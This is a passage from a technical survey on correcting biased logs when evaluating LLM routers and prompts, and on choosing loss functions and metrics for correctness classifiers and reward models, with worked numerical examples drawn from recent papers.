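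Evaluating a new language model in this way is harder, because the options are all the texts it could write. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, estimate how people would judge one model's replies from their rankings of another's. Each weight is the probability of the logged list of replies under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and it can become very large when the models differ. They found that they could weight only the set of replies and ignore the order in which a model listed them. If only seven replies are possible and people rank all of them, the replies can appear in 5,040 orders but form one set, so every weight becomes 1. The calculation still requires the probabilities of the replies, which commercial interfaces often do not provide, as *OTROPE* (2026) points out. A system that picks among a few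 instructions is easier to evaluate, because the calculation needs only the probabilities of the system's own choices.

### Hidden reasons for the choice

Correction is difficult when users picked the logged option themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Similarly, a developer's experience may affect both which assistant they choose and whether the code works. A classifier can't adjust for experience if the log doesn't record it. The propensities are also unknown. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the other logged information are enough to correct routing data.

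One option is to report a range of possible success rates. In the example log, A was right on 58 of the 100 queries it received. Its success rate across all 200 queries would be 29% if it had failed on the other 100, and 79% if it had succeeded on all of them. By the same reasoning, B's rate is between 36% and 86%. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the log which instruction is better without some assumption about why the system or the user chose as they did.

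Jin and Syrgkanis propose adding a small experiment. For some users, the system picks the model at random and records how they rate the output. The analysts use these ratings to learn how good a given output is for a given query. They then rerun every candidate model on stored queries, score the new outputs with what they learned, and average the scores for each model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to recover each model's true value, assuming, among other things, that exchanges are single-turn and that outputs depend on the user only through the recorded input. The large log is therefore optional, though it can make the estimates more precise. They tried six ways of combining the log with the experiment, on simulated data and on summarisation and coding tasks, and none was best in every case.

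Owners who have a program that checks answers can take a simpler approach. They can rerun a random sample of old queries with the instruction that the system did not choose, then use the program to label the results. A few hundred reruns may be more useful than an elaborate correction.

### A router trained on corrected logs

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, applied the doubly robust estimator to choosing among language models. They used two benchmarks that contain every model's result on every prompt, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models and 44,241 prompts), and simulated a partial log by keeping one model's result per prompt. They estimated the missing results with the doubly robust formula, limiting extreme values, and trained a router to minimise the estimated loss from not choosing the best model.

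On SPROUT, with cost left out of the score, a router that made no correction scored 66.9. The paper's router scored 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's results. A much simpler method, fitting a separate regression for each model without propensities, achieved most of that gain, scoring 83.3. Training an ordinary regression on the doubly robust estimates scored 83.5, so the doubly robust formula itself added very little here. Training directly on the quality of the final choice added a bit more. On RouterBench, the router's lead over the separate regressions disappeared when cost counted heavily. At the highest cost setting, it scored 47.6 and they scored 50.2.

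The simulated log also doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. The researchers made a model more likely to appear in the log for a prompt the more accurate it had been on that prompt. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a model that was right was about 2.7 times as likely to appear as one that was wrong. This accuracy isn't available to a real router in advance, and the prompt's text reveals it only in part, so a hidden factor influenced which model was logged. The good scores suggest that the methods tolerate a mild violation of the assumptions, but they don't show what would happen with a strong one.

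### Choosing among a thousand instructions

Weights grow with the number of options. If a system chooses evenly among 1,000 instructions, each has a propensity of 0.1% and each matching row counts 1,000 times. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, start from the observation that different instructions often lead to similar sentences. Their method asks how likely the old and new systems were to produce a sentence close to the logged one, and uses the ratio of those probabilities as the weight:

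weight = (probability of a similar sentence under the new rule) / (probability of a similar sentence under the old rule)

The system can then learn about many instructions from a single row. The support condition is also easier to meet, because the old system only needs to have had some chance of producing a similar sentence, whatever the instruction. The analyst has to decide how close two sentences must be to count as similar. A wide neighbourhood keeps the weights small but causes bias, because it groups sentences that users would judge differently. Narrowing it reduces the bias but increases the variance.

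In a synthetic test with 1,000 candidate instructions, the method did better with 500 logged rows than its competitors with 8,000. A more realistic test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The language model Mistral-7B wrote film descriptions for particular users, guided by one of 1,000 candidate prompts, and the log held 50,000 rows. The method improved the descriptions about five times as much as the alternatives on average. A model trained to imitate users' ratings, rather than people, scored the descriptions.

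Grouping similar sentences requires particular care when the reward is a correctness label. The sentences "so the coat cost $50" and "so the coat cost $48" are nearly identical by most measures of similarity, but only one is right. Kiyohara and colleagues identify differences in reward between neighbouring sentences as the main source of bias. Grouping makes sense when small changes in wording have small effects, as they probably do for film descriptions, but much less sense for arithmetic unless the measure of similarity gives the final answer great weight.

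### Routers that drift towards the largest model

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 routing methods on a benchmark that rewards speed as well as accuracy. In the main test, the routers chose among seven open-weight models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and a strong language model judged whether each answer was correct. The routers trained either with full feedback or with partial feedback from one model per query, which the researchers picked at random with equal probability. A perfect router would always choose the fastest model that answers correctly.

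| Router | Right answers, full feedback | Right answers, partial feedback | Fastest correct model chosen, full feedback | Fastest correct model chosen, partial feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 52.3% | 71.8% | 34.4% | 14.9% |
| Small neural network | 52.0% | 83.6% | 38.2% | 14.6% |
| BaRP | 76.6% | 88.6% | 21.5% | 9.7% |
| Avenger | 45.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 89.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

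With only one result per query to learn from, the routers became more accurate, by 24.7 percentage points on average, because they moved towards large, slow models. Avenger, which groups similar queries and ranks the models within each group, sent every query to the largest model. Li and colleagues explain that such a router can't learn whether a faster model would also have been right, so it favours large models as the safer choice.

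The training procedure, as described, suggests a further cause. With full feedback, several routers learned to predict the fastest correct model. With partial feedback, the same routers trained only on rows with correct answers and learned to predict which model had produced each answer. The target no longer included speed, even though the log recorded each response time. Among correct rows, a model appears in proportion to its propensity times its success rate. The propensities were equal here, so the most accurate model, usually the largest, appeared most often. This can't be the whole explanation, because BaRP learns from rewards and drifted almost as far.

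Training only on successes is worse still when the propensities are unequal. In the example log, the correct rows include 18 from A and 64 from B for easy queries, and 40 from A and 8 from B for hard ones. A router trained on them would choose B for easy queries and A for hard ones, as the old system did. Dividing each count by its propensity gives 90 for A and 80 for B on easy queries, and 50 for A and 40 for B on hard ones, so A is better for both. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced the random log with logs from three other selection policies. The trained routers closely followed whichever policy had produced their log, and none beat that policy on the benchmark's combined measure of accuracy and speed.

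They also let routers learn from a stream of queries over five rounds, with each router receiving only the results of its own choices. On the combined measure, where 1 is perfect, BaRP rose from 0.294 to 0.320, while the nearest-neighbour router and the small neural network barely changed. During training, BaRP picks models at random according to its current probabilities, and Wei and colleagues designed its loss to reward keeping those probabilities spread out. It therefore keeps collecting results from models it doesn't currently favour. The gain is small and comes from a single method, but it is what we would expect from the support condition, because a router that stops trying a model soon has no evidence that the model has become the better choice.

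### Users who give no feedback

Feedback can be missing for the option the system chose, as well as for the options it passed over. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, but only 2% of satisfied users press a feedback button, while 10% of dissatisfied users do. The log will contain 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44% instead of the true 80%. Weighting the feedback would correct this if the owner knew the two response rates, but an ordinary log doesn't contain them.

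Signals such as copying a reply are harder still, because they have no negative version. As with Meta's heart emoji, the lack of a copy is closer to missing feedback than to a complaint. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this with a method called ImplicitRM. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no facts:

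copy = preference × act of giving feedback

Preference is 1 if the user likes the reply. The act is 1 if the user is in a situation where they would copy a good reply, which is common for factual answers and rare for casual chat. Let g be the estimated probability that preference is 1, and t the estimated probability that the act is 1. The two variables define four groups, and the user copies the reply only when both are 1. The last column shows the probability of each group when g is 0.8, t is 0.3 and the user did not copy the reply.

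| Group | Copy? | Probability if there is no copy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it, active | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Dislikes it, active | No | (1 − g)t / (1 − gt) | 8% |
| Likes it, passive | No | g(1 − t) / (1 − gt) | 74% |
| Dislikes it, passive | No | (1 − g)(1 − t) / (1 − gt) | 18% |

A simple classifier would label this uncopied reply 0. ImplicitRM treats it as 74% liked.

The training procedure follows from the probability of the data. A copy has probability gt, and the absence of one has probability 1 − gt. The logarithm of 1 − gt doesn't separate into a part for g and a part for t, so Wang and colleagues maximise a lower bound that averages over the four groups. Within each group both hidden facts are known, so the bound does separate, and it leaves one loss for each estimator:

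preference loss = −[w log g + (1 − w) log(1 − g)]

feedback loss = −[v log t + (1 − v) log(1 − t)]

Both losses are cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. For a copied reply, w and v are 1. For an uncopied reply, w is the probability of "likes it, passive" (0.74 in the example) and v is the probability of "dislikes it, active" (0.08). At each training step, the method computes w and v from the current estimates, then holds them fixed while it adjusts the two estimators. After training, the owner keeps the preference estimator as the reward model.

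Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, which is a strong assumption. The log shows only how often users copy replies of a given kind, which determines the product of g and t but neither factor. A copy rate of 24% fits a reply that 80% of users like and 30% would act on as well as it fits one that 30% like and 80% would act on. The two losses are symmetric, so swapping the estimators would leave the fit unchanged. Only something outside the formulas, such as the starting values or the design of the estimators, can tell them apart. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem in thumbs ratings, where many combinations of quality and response rates fit the data equally well. It adds rough outside knowledge of how often users respond and how much that varies by topic. In simulations, this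 recovered the true average quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points.

ImplicitRM's results come from simulated feedback too. Wang and colleagues took three preference datasets with known true labels, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and randomly hid many of the positive labels, with a probability that depended on the true label. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

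| Dataset | Missing feedback counted as negative | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating missing feedback as dislike, and several older methods achieve much of it. But both halves of ImplicitRM contribute. On UltraFeedback, R² fell to 0.395 when the researchers stopped the feedback estimator from learning, and to 0.446 when they removed the group of users who like a reply but give no feedback. The advantage over treating missing feedback as dislike was largest when feedback was scarce, at about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies received feedback, compared with about 0.10 when 90% did.

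Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones. ImplicitRM assumes that every copy means approval, so it misreads copies made by accident or to show a colleague the chatbot's mistakes. Users may also approve of a reply that is incorrect. For a correctness classifier, the owner can avoid most of these problems by having people check a random sample of replies, say 2%. Every reply then has the same known probability of being checked, whether or not its user gave feedback.

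## Choosing the loss function

A loss function turns a prediction and its label into a number that is higher when the prediction is worse. Training adjusts the classifier to make the total as small as possible. An engineer can choose a pointwise loss, which compares one output's score with its label, or a pairwise loss, which compares the scores of two outputs.

Most classifiers compute a raw score s, which can be any number, and convert it to a probability p with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The raw score is the log-odds of being right, meaning the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

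### Cross-entropy and squared error

Binary cross-entropy is the standard loss for right-or-wrong labels. For a label c of 1 or 0, it is

L = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

If the output is right, a prediction of 90% costs 0.11 and a prediction of 10% costs 2.30. The gradient, which determines how far training moves the raw score, follows from the chain rule:

dL/dp = (p − c) / (p(1 − p))

dp/ds = p(1 − p)

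dL/ds = p − c

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label. If a wrong output has a 73% predicted chance of being right, training pushes its score down with a force of 0.73. If a right output has an 88% predicted chance, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.12. Suppose the classifier can't tell 100 outputs apart, and 70 of them are right. At p = 0.7, the 70 upward pushes of 0.3 cancel the 30 downward pushes of 0.7, so training settles there. This is why we can read the predictions as probabilities, although large networks are often overconfident.

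Squared error, L = (p − c)², is also lowest at 0.7 in this example. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) uses it to train a reward model for code on labels that record whether a program passed its tests. Squared error corrects confident mistakes slowly because its gradient with respect to the raw score, 2(p − c)p(1 − p), almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident, even if it is wrong. For a wrong output with a raw score of 6, the cross-entropy gradient is nearly 1 and the squared-error gradient is about 0.005. However, the squared error from a single mistaken label never exceeds 1, whereas the cross-entropy has no upper limit. Squared error also suits numerical ratings, for which engineers usually drop the sigmoid and compare the score with the rating directly.

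### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, can rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives each team a score and sets the probability that team 1 beats team 2 to σ(s₁ − s₂). Ouyang and colleagues used the same idea to train a reward model on people's preferences. With correctness labels, an engineer can pair a right output with a wrong one for the same query and minimise

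L = −log σ(s_right − s_wrong)

The gradient pushes the right output's score up and the wrong output's score down by the same amount, so their average doesn't move.

A short calculation shows how this loss relates to cross-entropy. Suppose instruction A succeeds on a query with probability p_A and instruction B with probability p_B, independently. If exactly one of them succeeded, the probability that it was A is

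p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)] = σ(s_A − s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the log-odds of success. With success rates of 80% and 50%, this gives 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. Both losses therefore aim at the same log-odds, but the pairwise loss learns only the differences between them within a query.

For the coat question in the example log, the classifier gives the right answer, $50, a raw score of 2 and the wrong answer, $48, a raw score of 1. The table shows both losses before and after we subtract 2 from each score.

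| | $50 | $48 | Summed cross-entropy | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 0.127 + 1.313 = 1.44 | 0.31 |
| Both lowered by 2 | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) | 0.693 + 0.313 = 1.01 | 0.31 |

Cross-entropy falls because the original probabilities summed to 1.61, although only one answer was correct. The pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between the two scores, stays the same because that gap is still 1. Best-of-n selects the answer "$50" in both cases.

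Cross-entropy determines the absolute level of the scores, while the pairwise loss determines only their order and spacing within a query. Best-of-n selection uses only the order, but the level matters when a system compares a score with a threshold. For example, a system that rejects any answer with a probability below 40% would accept $48 with the original scores and reject it with the lowered ones. A system that generates candidates one at a time and stops when one scores high enough also needs a reliable level. Adding one constant to all of a pairwise model's scores afterwards can't correct the level, because the error may differ from query to query.

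### Losses for graded feedback

Some labels have more than two levels. A coding log might record that a program didn't run, failed most tests, passed most tests or passed them all. Squared error on the numbers 1 to 4 would treat the steps between grades as equally large. Ordinal regression assumes only that the grades are in order. It learns a score s for each output and a set of cut-points θ between the grades:

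P(grade = k) = σ(θₖ − s) − σ(θₖ₋₁ − s)

The second term is 0 for the lowest grade, and the first term is 1 for the highest. The loss is −log of the probability of the logged grade. With cut-points at −2, 0 and 2, a program with a score of 1 has probabilities of 5%, 22%, 46% and 27% for the four grades. The loss is 0.77 if it passed most tests and 3.05 if it didn't run. The probability of the top grade can be used as the probability that the output is correct. WildReward also uses a loss that depends on the order of its labels.

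Judges can also grade comparisons, for example by calling one output "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies ordinal regression to the difference between two scores, so the difference has to match both the direction and strength of the preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) keeps cross-entropy but allows labels between 0 and 1, so "slightly better" might count as 0.7. A tie might count as 0.5, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. A plain Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for ties, and discarding them wastes labels.

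*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict a probability for every rating an output could receive. The probability that output 1 beats output 2 is then the probability that its rating is higher:

P(1 beats 2) = Σ P(rating₁ = k) · P(rating₂ < k), summed over all ratings k

The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to give the ratings the absolute scale that Bradley-Terry scores lack. These labels raised accuracy on PPE correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points at four model sizes, but lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

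### Order consistency

A system that keeps only the highest-scoring output may not need the Bradley-Terry loss, even when its data consist of comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that such a system needs only order consistency, which means the reward model ranks outputs in the same order as their true quality. Any increasing function of the true quality would lead to the same choices.

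Nobody observes true quality, so Sun and colleagues work from judges' noisy comparisons. They assume that judges do no worse than chance and become more reliable as the difference in quality grows. They prove that a model that nearly always agrees with the judges will, with high probability, also agree with the true order. The theorem requires agreement above 85%, which no model can reach on new comparisons if 30% of the judges' labels are wrong, so it is of little use for very noisy data.

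Any loss that produces the right order is therefore suitable. As an alternative, Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair and training an ordinary classifier, with label 1 for the preferred output and 0 for the other. If the classifier gets both labels right, it also gets the order right, so the probability of a wrong order is at most the sum of the probabilities of the two classification errors. Engineers can then use standard tools such as decision trees, which don't fit the paired structure of the Bradley-Terry loss. The resulting score reflects an output's chance of winning a comparison, not its chance of being correct.

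They compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two sets of chat prompts. Each reward model was a small network or a set of decision trees that read a numerical representation of the text, and it was tested on picking the best of 500 outputs. The classifiers generally picked better outputs. When the researchers varied the share of wrong preference labels from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better below about 10%, but the classifiers got worse more slowly as errors increased. The classifiers also did better at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but the labels in those runs had error rates in the upper half of that range.

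These experiments used existing reward models for both the preferences and the final scores, and the simulated errors were random, except that they were more common in close comparisons. The results suggest that a classifier works better with noisy preferences and that Bradley-Terry may work better with clean ones. The experiments didn't test systematic errors, such as a preference for flattery.

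Sun and colleagues also compared outputs to different queries. Two outputs from the same model to the same query are often similar in quality, so judges make more mistakes when comparing them. Comparisons across queries produced substantially better reward models, especially when the outputs to each query were alike. This reason for comparing across queries doesn't apply when a program checks each answer separately, but a log with partial feedback contains no other pairs. A classifier trained on such pairs would partly learn which queries are easy, which doesn't help it choose among options for one query.

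### When pairwise losses provably help

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study logs with a numerical reward for each of several outputs per query. They compare squared error on the rewards with squared error on the differences between them:

pointwise: Σ [f(x, a) − r]²

pairwise: Σ [(f(x, a) − f(x, a′)) − (r − r′)]²

Here f is the model's score, and a and a′ are two options for the same query x, with rewards r and r′. The true reward is assumed to be the sum of a part the model can learn and a shift that depends only on the query, such as its difficulty. The shift may be too complicated for the model to represent, but it cancels out in the pairwise loss.

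In a worked example from the paper's appendix, the log again favours the worse instruction. In our terms, instruction A scores 0.125 higher than B on every query, but the old system used A for only a quarter of the easy queries and three quarters of the hard ones.

| Instruction | Reward on easy queries | Reward on hard queries | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
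| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The model's inputs don't include query difficulty, and training has to select one of two scoring functions. One has the correct gap of 0.125 in favour of A, but its scores are too low for easy queries. The other gives each instruction its average from the log. The pointwise loss selects the averages because they fit better, with a mean squared error of 0.105 compared with 0.281, and the system then uses B for every query. The pairwise loss selects the function with the correct gap as soon as the log contains one query with both instructions. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, it doesn't require the probabilities with which the old system chose each instruction, but it does require the outcomes of both instructions on the same query.

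When the scoring function comes from a finite list, the pointwise error bound includes a term for the query shift, but the pairwise bound doesn't. For linear models, Lee and colleagues show that neither loss always has the better bound. Pairwise loss has the advantage when queries differ greatly in ways that the model can't represent. Pointwise loss can do better when the model can represent the whole reward and the log seldom contains two options that differ in the way that matters, because subtracting one reward from the other then discards useful information about their levels.

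They illustrated this with simulated logs of 200 queries and eight outputs per query. Without a query shift, pointwise loss led to better choices than pairwise loss in every simulation whose log contained both types of output. When only 2% of the logged outputs were of the less common type, pairwise loss overtook pointwise loss as the shift grew.

Lee and colleagues also tested linear scorers on real text. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and scored the responses with three existing reward models. Scorers trained with pairwise loss selected significantly better responses under all three reward models when each training prompt had at least 64 labelled responses, though few logs of real use have even ten per prompt. With 512 per prompt, pairwise loss reduced the average gap between the selected response's reward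 and the best available reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% under the three models.

The theorems cover squared losses, and Lee and colleagues leave Bradley-Terry to future work. Their assumption also fits correctness labels imperfectly, because an easier query can't add ten percentage points to success rates of both 60% and 95%. It could add the same amount to both log-odds, and that shift would cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss.

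### Evidence from PRISM and V1

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examine reward models that score each step of a solution. In the training set PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. The researchers argue that cross-entropy training on such data produces models that give high scores to plausible mistakes. On the test set PRMBench, the existing model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps.

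Their explanation resembles the coat example. Suppose a correct step scores 0.85 and a nearly correct one 0.80. The order is already right, but pointwise cross-entropy still pushes the second score hard towards 0, which may weaken the features the two steps share. A pairwise loss only widens the gap between the scores. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned the existing model on the same correct and incorrect steps with each loss. The model accepted 67.3% of wrong steps after pointwise training and 61.8% after pairwise training.

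PRISM, the full method, adds harder examples by presenting a later step from the same solution too early, and trains on easy pairs before difficult ones. It reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

The comparison of the two losses is hard to interpret because the share of wrong steps that a model accepts depends on its threshold, and pairwise loss doesn't control the level of the scores. The model trained with pairwise loss may only have become stricter. PRISM had a better balance of errors than the original model across many thresholds, but that test doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the other changes. Agrawal and colleagues also offer a proof that pairwise training reduces false acceptances at any given rate of true acceptances. However, they assume that pairwise training raises the scores of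 correct steps and lowers those of incorrect ones, which is most of what they need to prove.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models score their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. With 16 solutions per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, judging in pairs raised accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3% on the programming benchmark CodeContests and by ten percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, it raised another model's accuracy from 28.3% to 33.3%.

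Separate judging did worse partly because its scores clustered near the maximum. On one problem, the model gave 12 of 16 programs full marks, although only four were correct, and it chose one that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing two programs side by side revealed the difference in speed. Pairwise judging also did better when both methods could make the same number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on coding benchmarks using pairwise judging, compared with 33% using separate judging.

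Singh and colleagues then trained a model to write programs and judge them at the same time. Judging programs in pairs beat judging them separately by 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points on three coding benchmarks. However, the reward for judging was still absolute, because the model gave each program in a pair its own score and earned a reward only if that score was within 0.2 of the correct label, 1 or 0. V1 is therefore good evidence for showing a judge two outputs at once, but not for using a pairwise loss to train a classifier that reads one output at a time.

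### Imbalance, noise and queries without pairs

If 90% of the outputs in a log are right, a cross-entropy classifier with no useful features will give every output a 90% probability of being right. This probability is correct, but it may hide a failure to recognise wrong answers. A common remedy is to give the rarer label more weight. Counting each wrong output nine times divides the predicted odds of being right by nine, which moves the prediction to 50%. Multiplying the odds by nine recovers the true probability. Training on pairs of one right and one wrong output for the same query balances the labels automatically, but queries with a more even mix contribute more pairs. Eight outputs make 16 pairs if four are right and only seven if one is right. Averaging the loss within each query keeps the queries with more pairs from dominating.

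Label errors also affect the two kinds of loss differently. Suppose all eight outputs for a query are correct, but a checker rejects one because of its format. Cross-entropy then uses one wrong label among eight, while the pairwise loss uses seven pairs that all train the classifier to score that format lower. If a broken test instead rejects all eight outputs, cross-entropy uses eight wrong labels, but the pairwise loss is unaffected because there is no accepted output to pair with a rejected one.

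Pairwise training needs a right and a wrong output for the same query, so it cannot use queries whose outputs are all right or all wrong. If each output independently has a 90% chance of being right, only 34% of queries with four outputs will have mixed results. Cross-entropy can use the rest too. Queries on which every output failed are particularly useful for training a system that must recognise when to return no answer. Singh and colleagues also excluded pairs of two wrong programs, because their model wrote the programs it judged and such pairs could push it towards writing empty programs that were easy to mark as wrong.

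Engineers can also add the two kinds of loss together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one model with two outputs, one using the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and the other using squared error on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. On prompts unlike the training data, the Bradley-Terry output selected better responses than a model trained with Bradley-Terry alone. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse in best-of-n selection than Bradley-Terry alone, because the ratings model was weak. The benefit seems to come from sharing the internal representation between the two outputs.

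The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation.

| Situation | Loss to try first |
|---|---|
| The log has one outcome per query | Cross-entropy |
| The system uses a threshold, stops early or may return no answer | Cross-entropy |
| The labels are numerical ratings | Squared error |
| The labels are ordered grades | Ordinal regression |
| Many queries have both right and wrong outputs, the labels are clean, and the system only picks the best | Bradley-Terry, with cross-entropy as a comparison |
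| The labels are noisy preferences between two outputs | A classifier trained on the split pairs |
| Judges record ties or the strength of their preferences | Bradley-Terry with labels between 0 and 1, or ordinal regression on the score difference |
| The system needs both a good order and a reliable level | Cross-entropy plus Bradley-Terry |

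## Building the classifier and testing it before use

Cross-entropy and its alternatives can train many kinds of classifier, from decision trees that run on a laptop to a language model that writes a review of each answer. To choose among these classifiers, an owner needs to know what the usual performance metrics do and don't measure.

### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of outputs that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier usually predicts "right" when it gives an output a probability above 50% of being right. Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are right. If 90% of the outputs are right, a program that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate but can't help anyone choose between outputs.

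AUROC measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong output at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half a win:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

The program that always predicts "right" has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair ties. Calculating AUROC requires enough right and wrong outputs. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports it only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes on one set of exam questions to qualify.

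Calibration error measures whether the probabilities are accurate. The analyst groups outputs with similar predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of right outputs, and averages the gaps by bin size:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |average prediction in bin b − share right in bin b|

Suppose 60 outputs score about 0.9 and 75% of them are right, while 40 score about 0.3 and 30% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

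Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out. A classifier that gives every output the base rate has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. In the rheumatology study, by contrast, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a respectable AUROC of 0.811 but was so overconfident that its calibration error was 0.331.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The analyst can use fresh labelled outputs to fit a curve that converts each score into the success rate seen at that score. If the curve always rises, it leaves the order of the outputs and the AUROC unchanged, so recalibration can't help a classifier that ranks badly.

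### From decision trees to written critiques

The classifiers that need the least computation use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Boosted trees are a common choice. Each decision tree sorts examples by their features and adds a number to the score, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, as *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes. To choose instructions, Sun and colleagues gave boosted trees the embeddings of the query and the instruction, and used the same settings for every task and language model. They also tried training on pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful instruction, but this did no better on the school mathematics problems they tested.

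Boosted trees usually train in minutes on an ordinary processor, and a few thousand rows are enough for a first attempt. However, an embedding may lose the difference between "$48" and "$50", so trees are better suited to choosing an instruction than to checking arithmetic.

A fine-tuned language model takes the whole text of the query and output as input. Engineers can train it to answer yes or no when asked whether the output is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Alternatively, they can replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, which Liu and colleagues describe as the general practice for reward models that return only a score. Either version needs only one pass through the text. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained yes-or-no classifiers with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 records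 per model, and scoring took about 0.125 seconds per output. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This saves memory, but every training step still runs through the full model.

The most resource-intensive classifiers write a critique before the verdict. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained one for computer code. It reads a task and a program, writes a short diagnosis and then outputs "pass" or "fail". The probability of "pass" is the score. They first trained the critic on a few thousand programs, each with its test result and either a critique from a stronger model or the type of failure. They then trained it alongside the model that wrote the programs, generating eight new programs for each problem and running the tests on all of them, so this method needs a large supply of problems with tests.

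| Classifier for code | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with instructions to act as a critic | 0.213 | 0.604 |
| Reward model that outputs only a number | 0.108 | 0.689 |
| ExecuCritic | 0.061 | 0.728 |

The critique may not account for the whole improvement, because Cao and He credit part of it to training the critic and the programmer together. Liu and colleagues cite better-controlled comparisons, in which reward models with and without critiques started from the same language model. In one comparison, the reward models picked from 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the problems were unlike those in their training data. The chosen answers were right 44.6% of the time with critiques and about 39% without.

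Reward models that write text are slower, however, than those that output only a number. Liu and colleagues cite one comparison in which scoring 1,000 outputs took 92.5 seconds with a model that wrote text and 18.7 seconds with a number-only model. In another, the difference was more than a hundredfold. Since best-of-n scores every candidate, they suggest using a fast classifier on all of them and the text-writing critic only on those whose scores are uncertain or near the top.

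### The Generalized Correctness Models study

Many systems estimate correctness by asking a language model to judge its own answers, on the assumption that the model has some private information about them. Xiao and colleagues tested this assumption, then tested whether a classifier trained on records from many models is better than one trained on records from a single model.

Eight language models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The models wrote full responses, and a judge that had the right answers labelled each response for correctness. For each model, about 10,000 records were used for training and about 3,500 for testing. The test questions were the same for every model, which kept them out of the training data.

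To look for private information, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's.

| Predictor | Model whose answers it judged | AUROC, query only | AUROC, query and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
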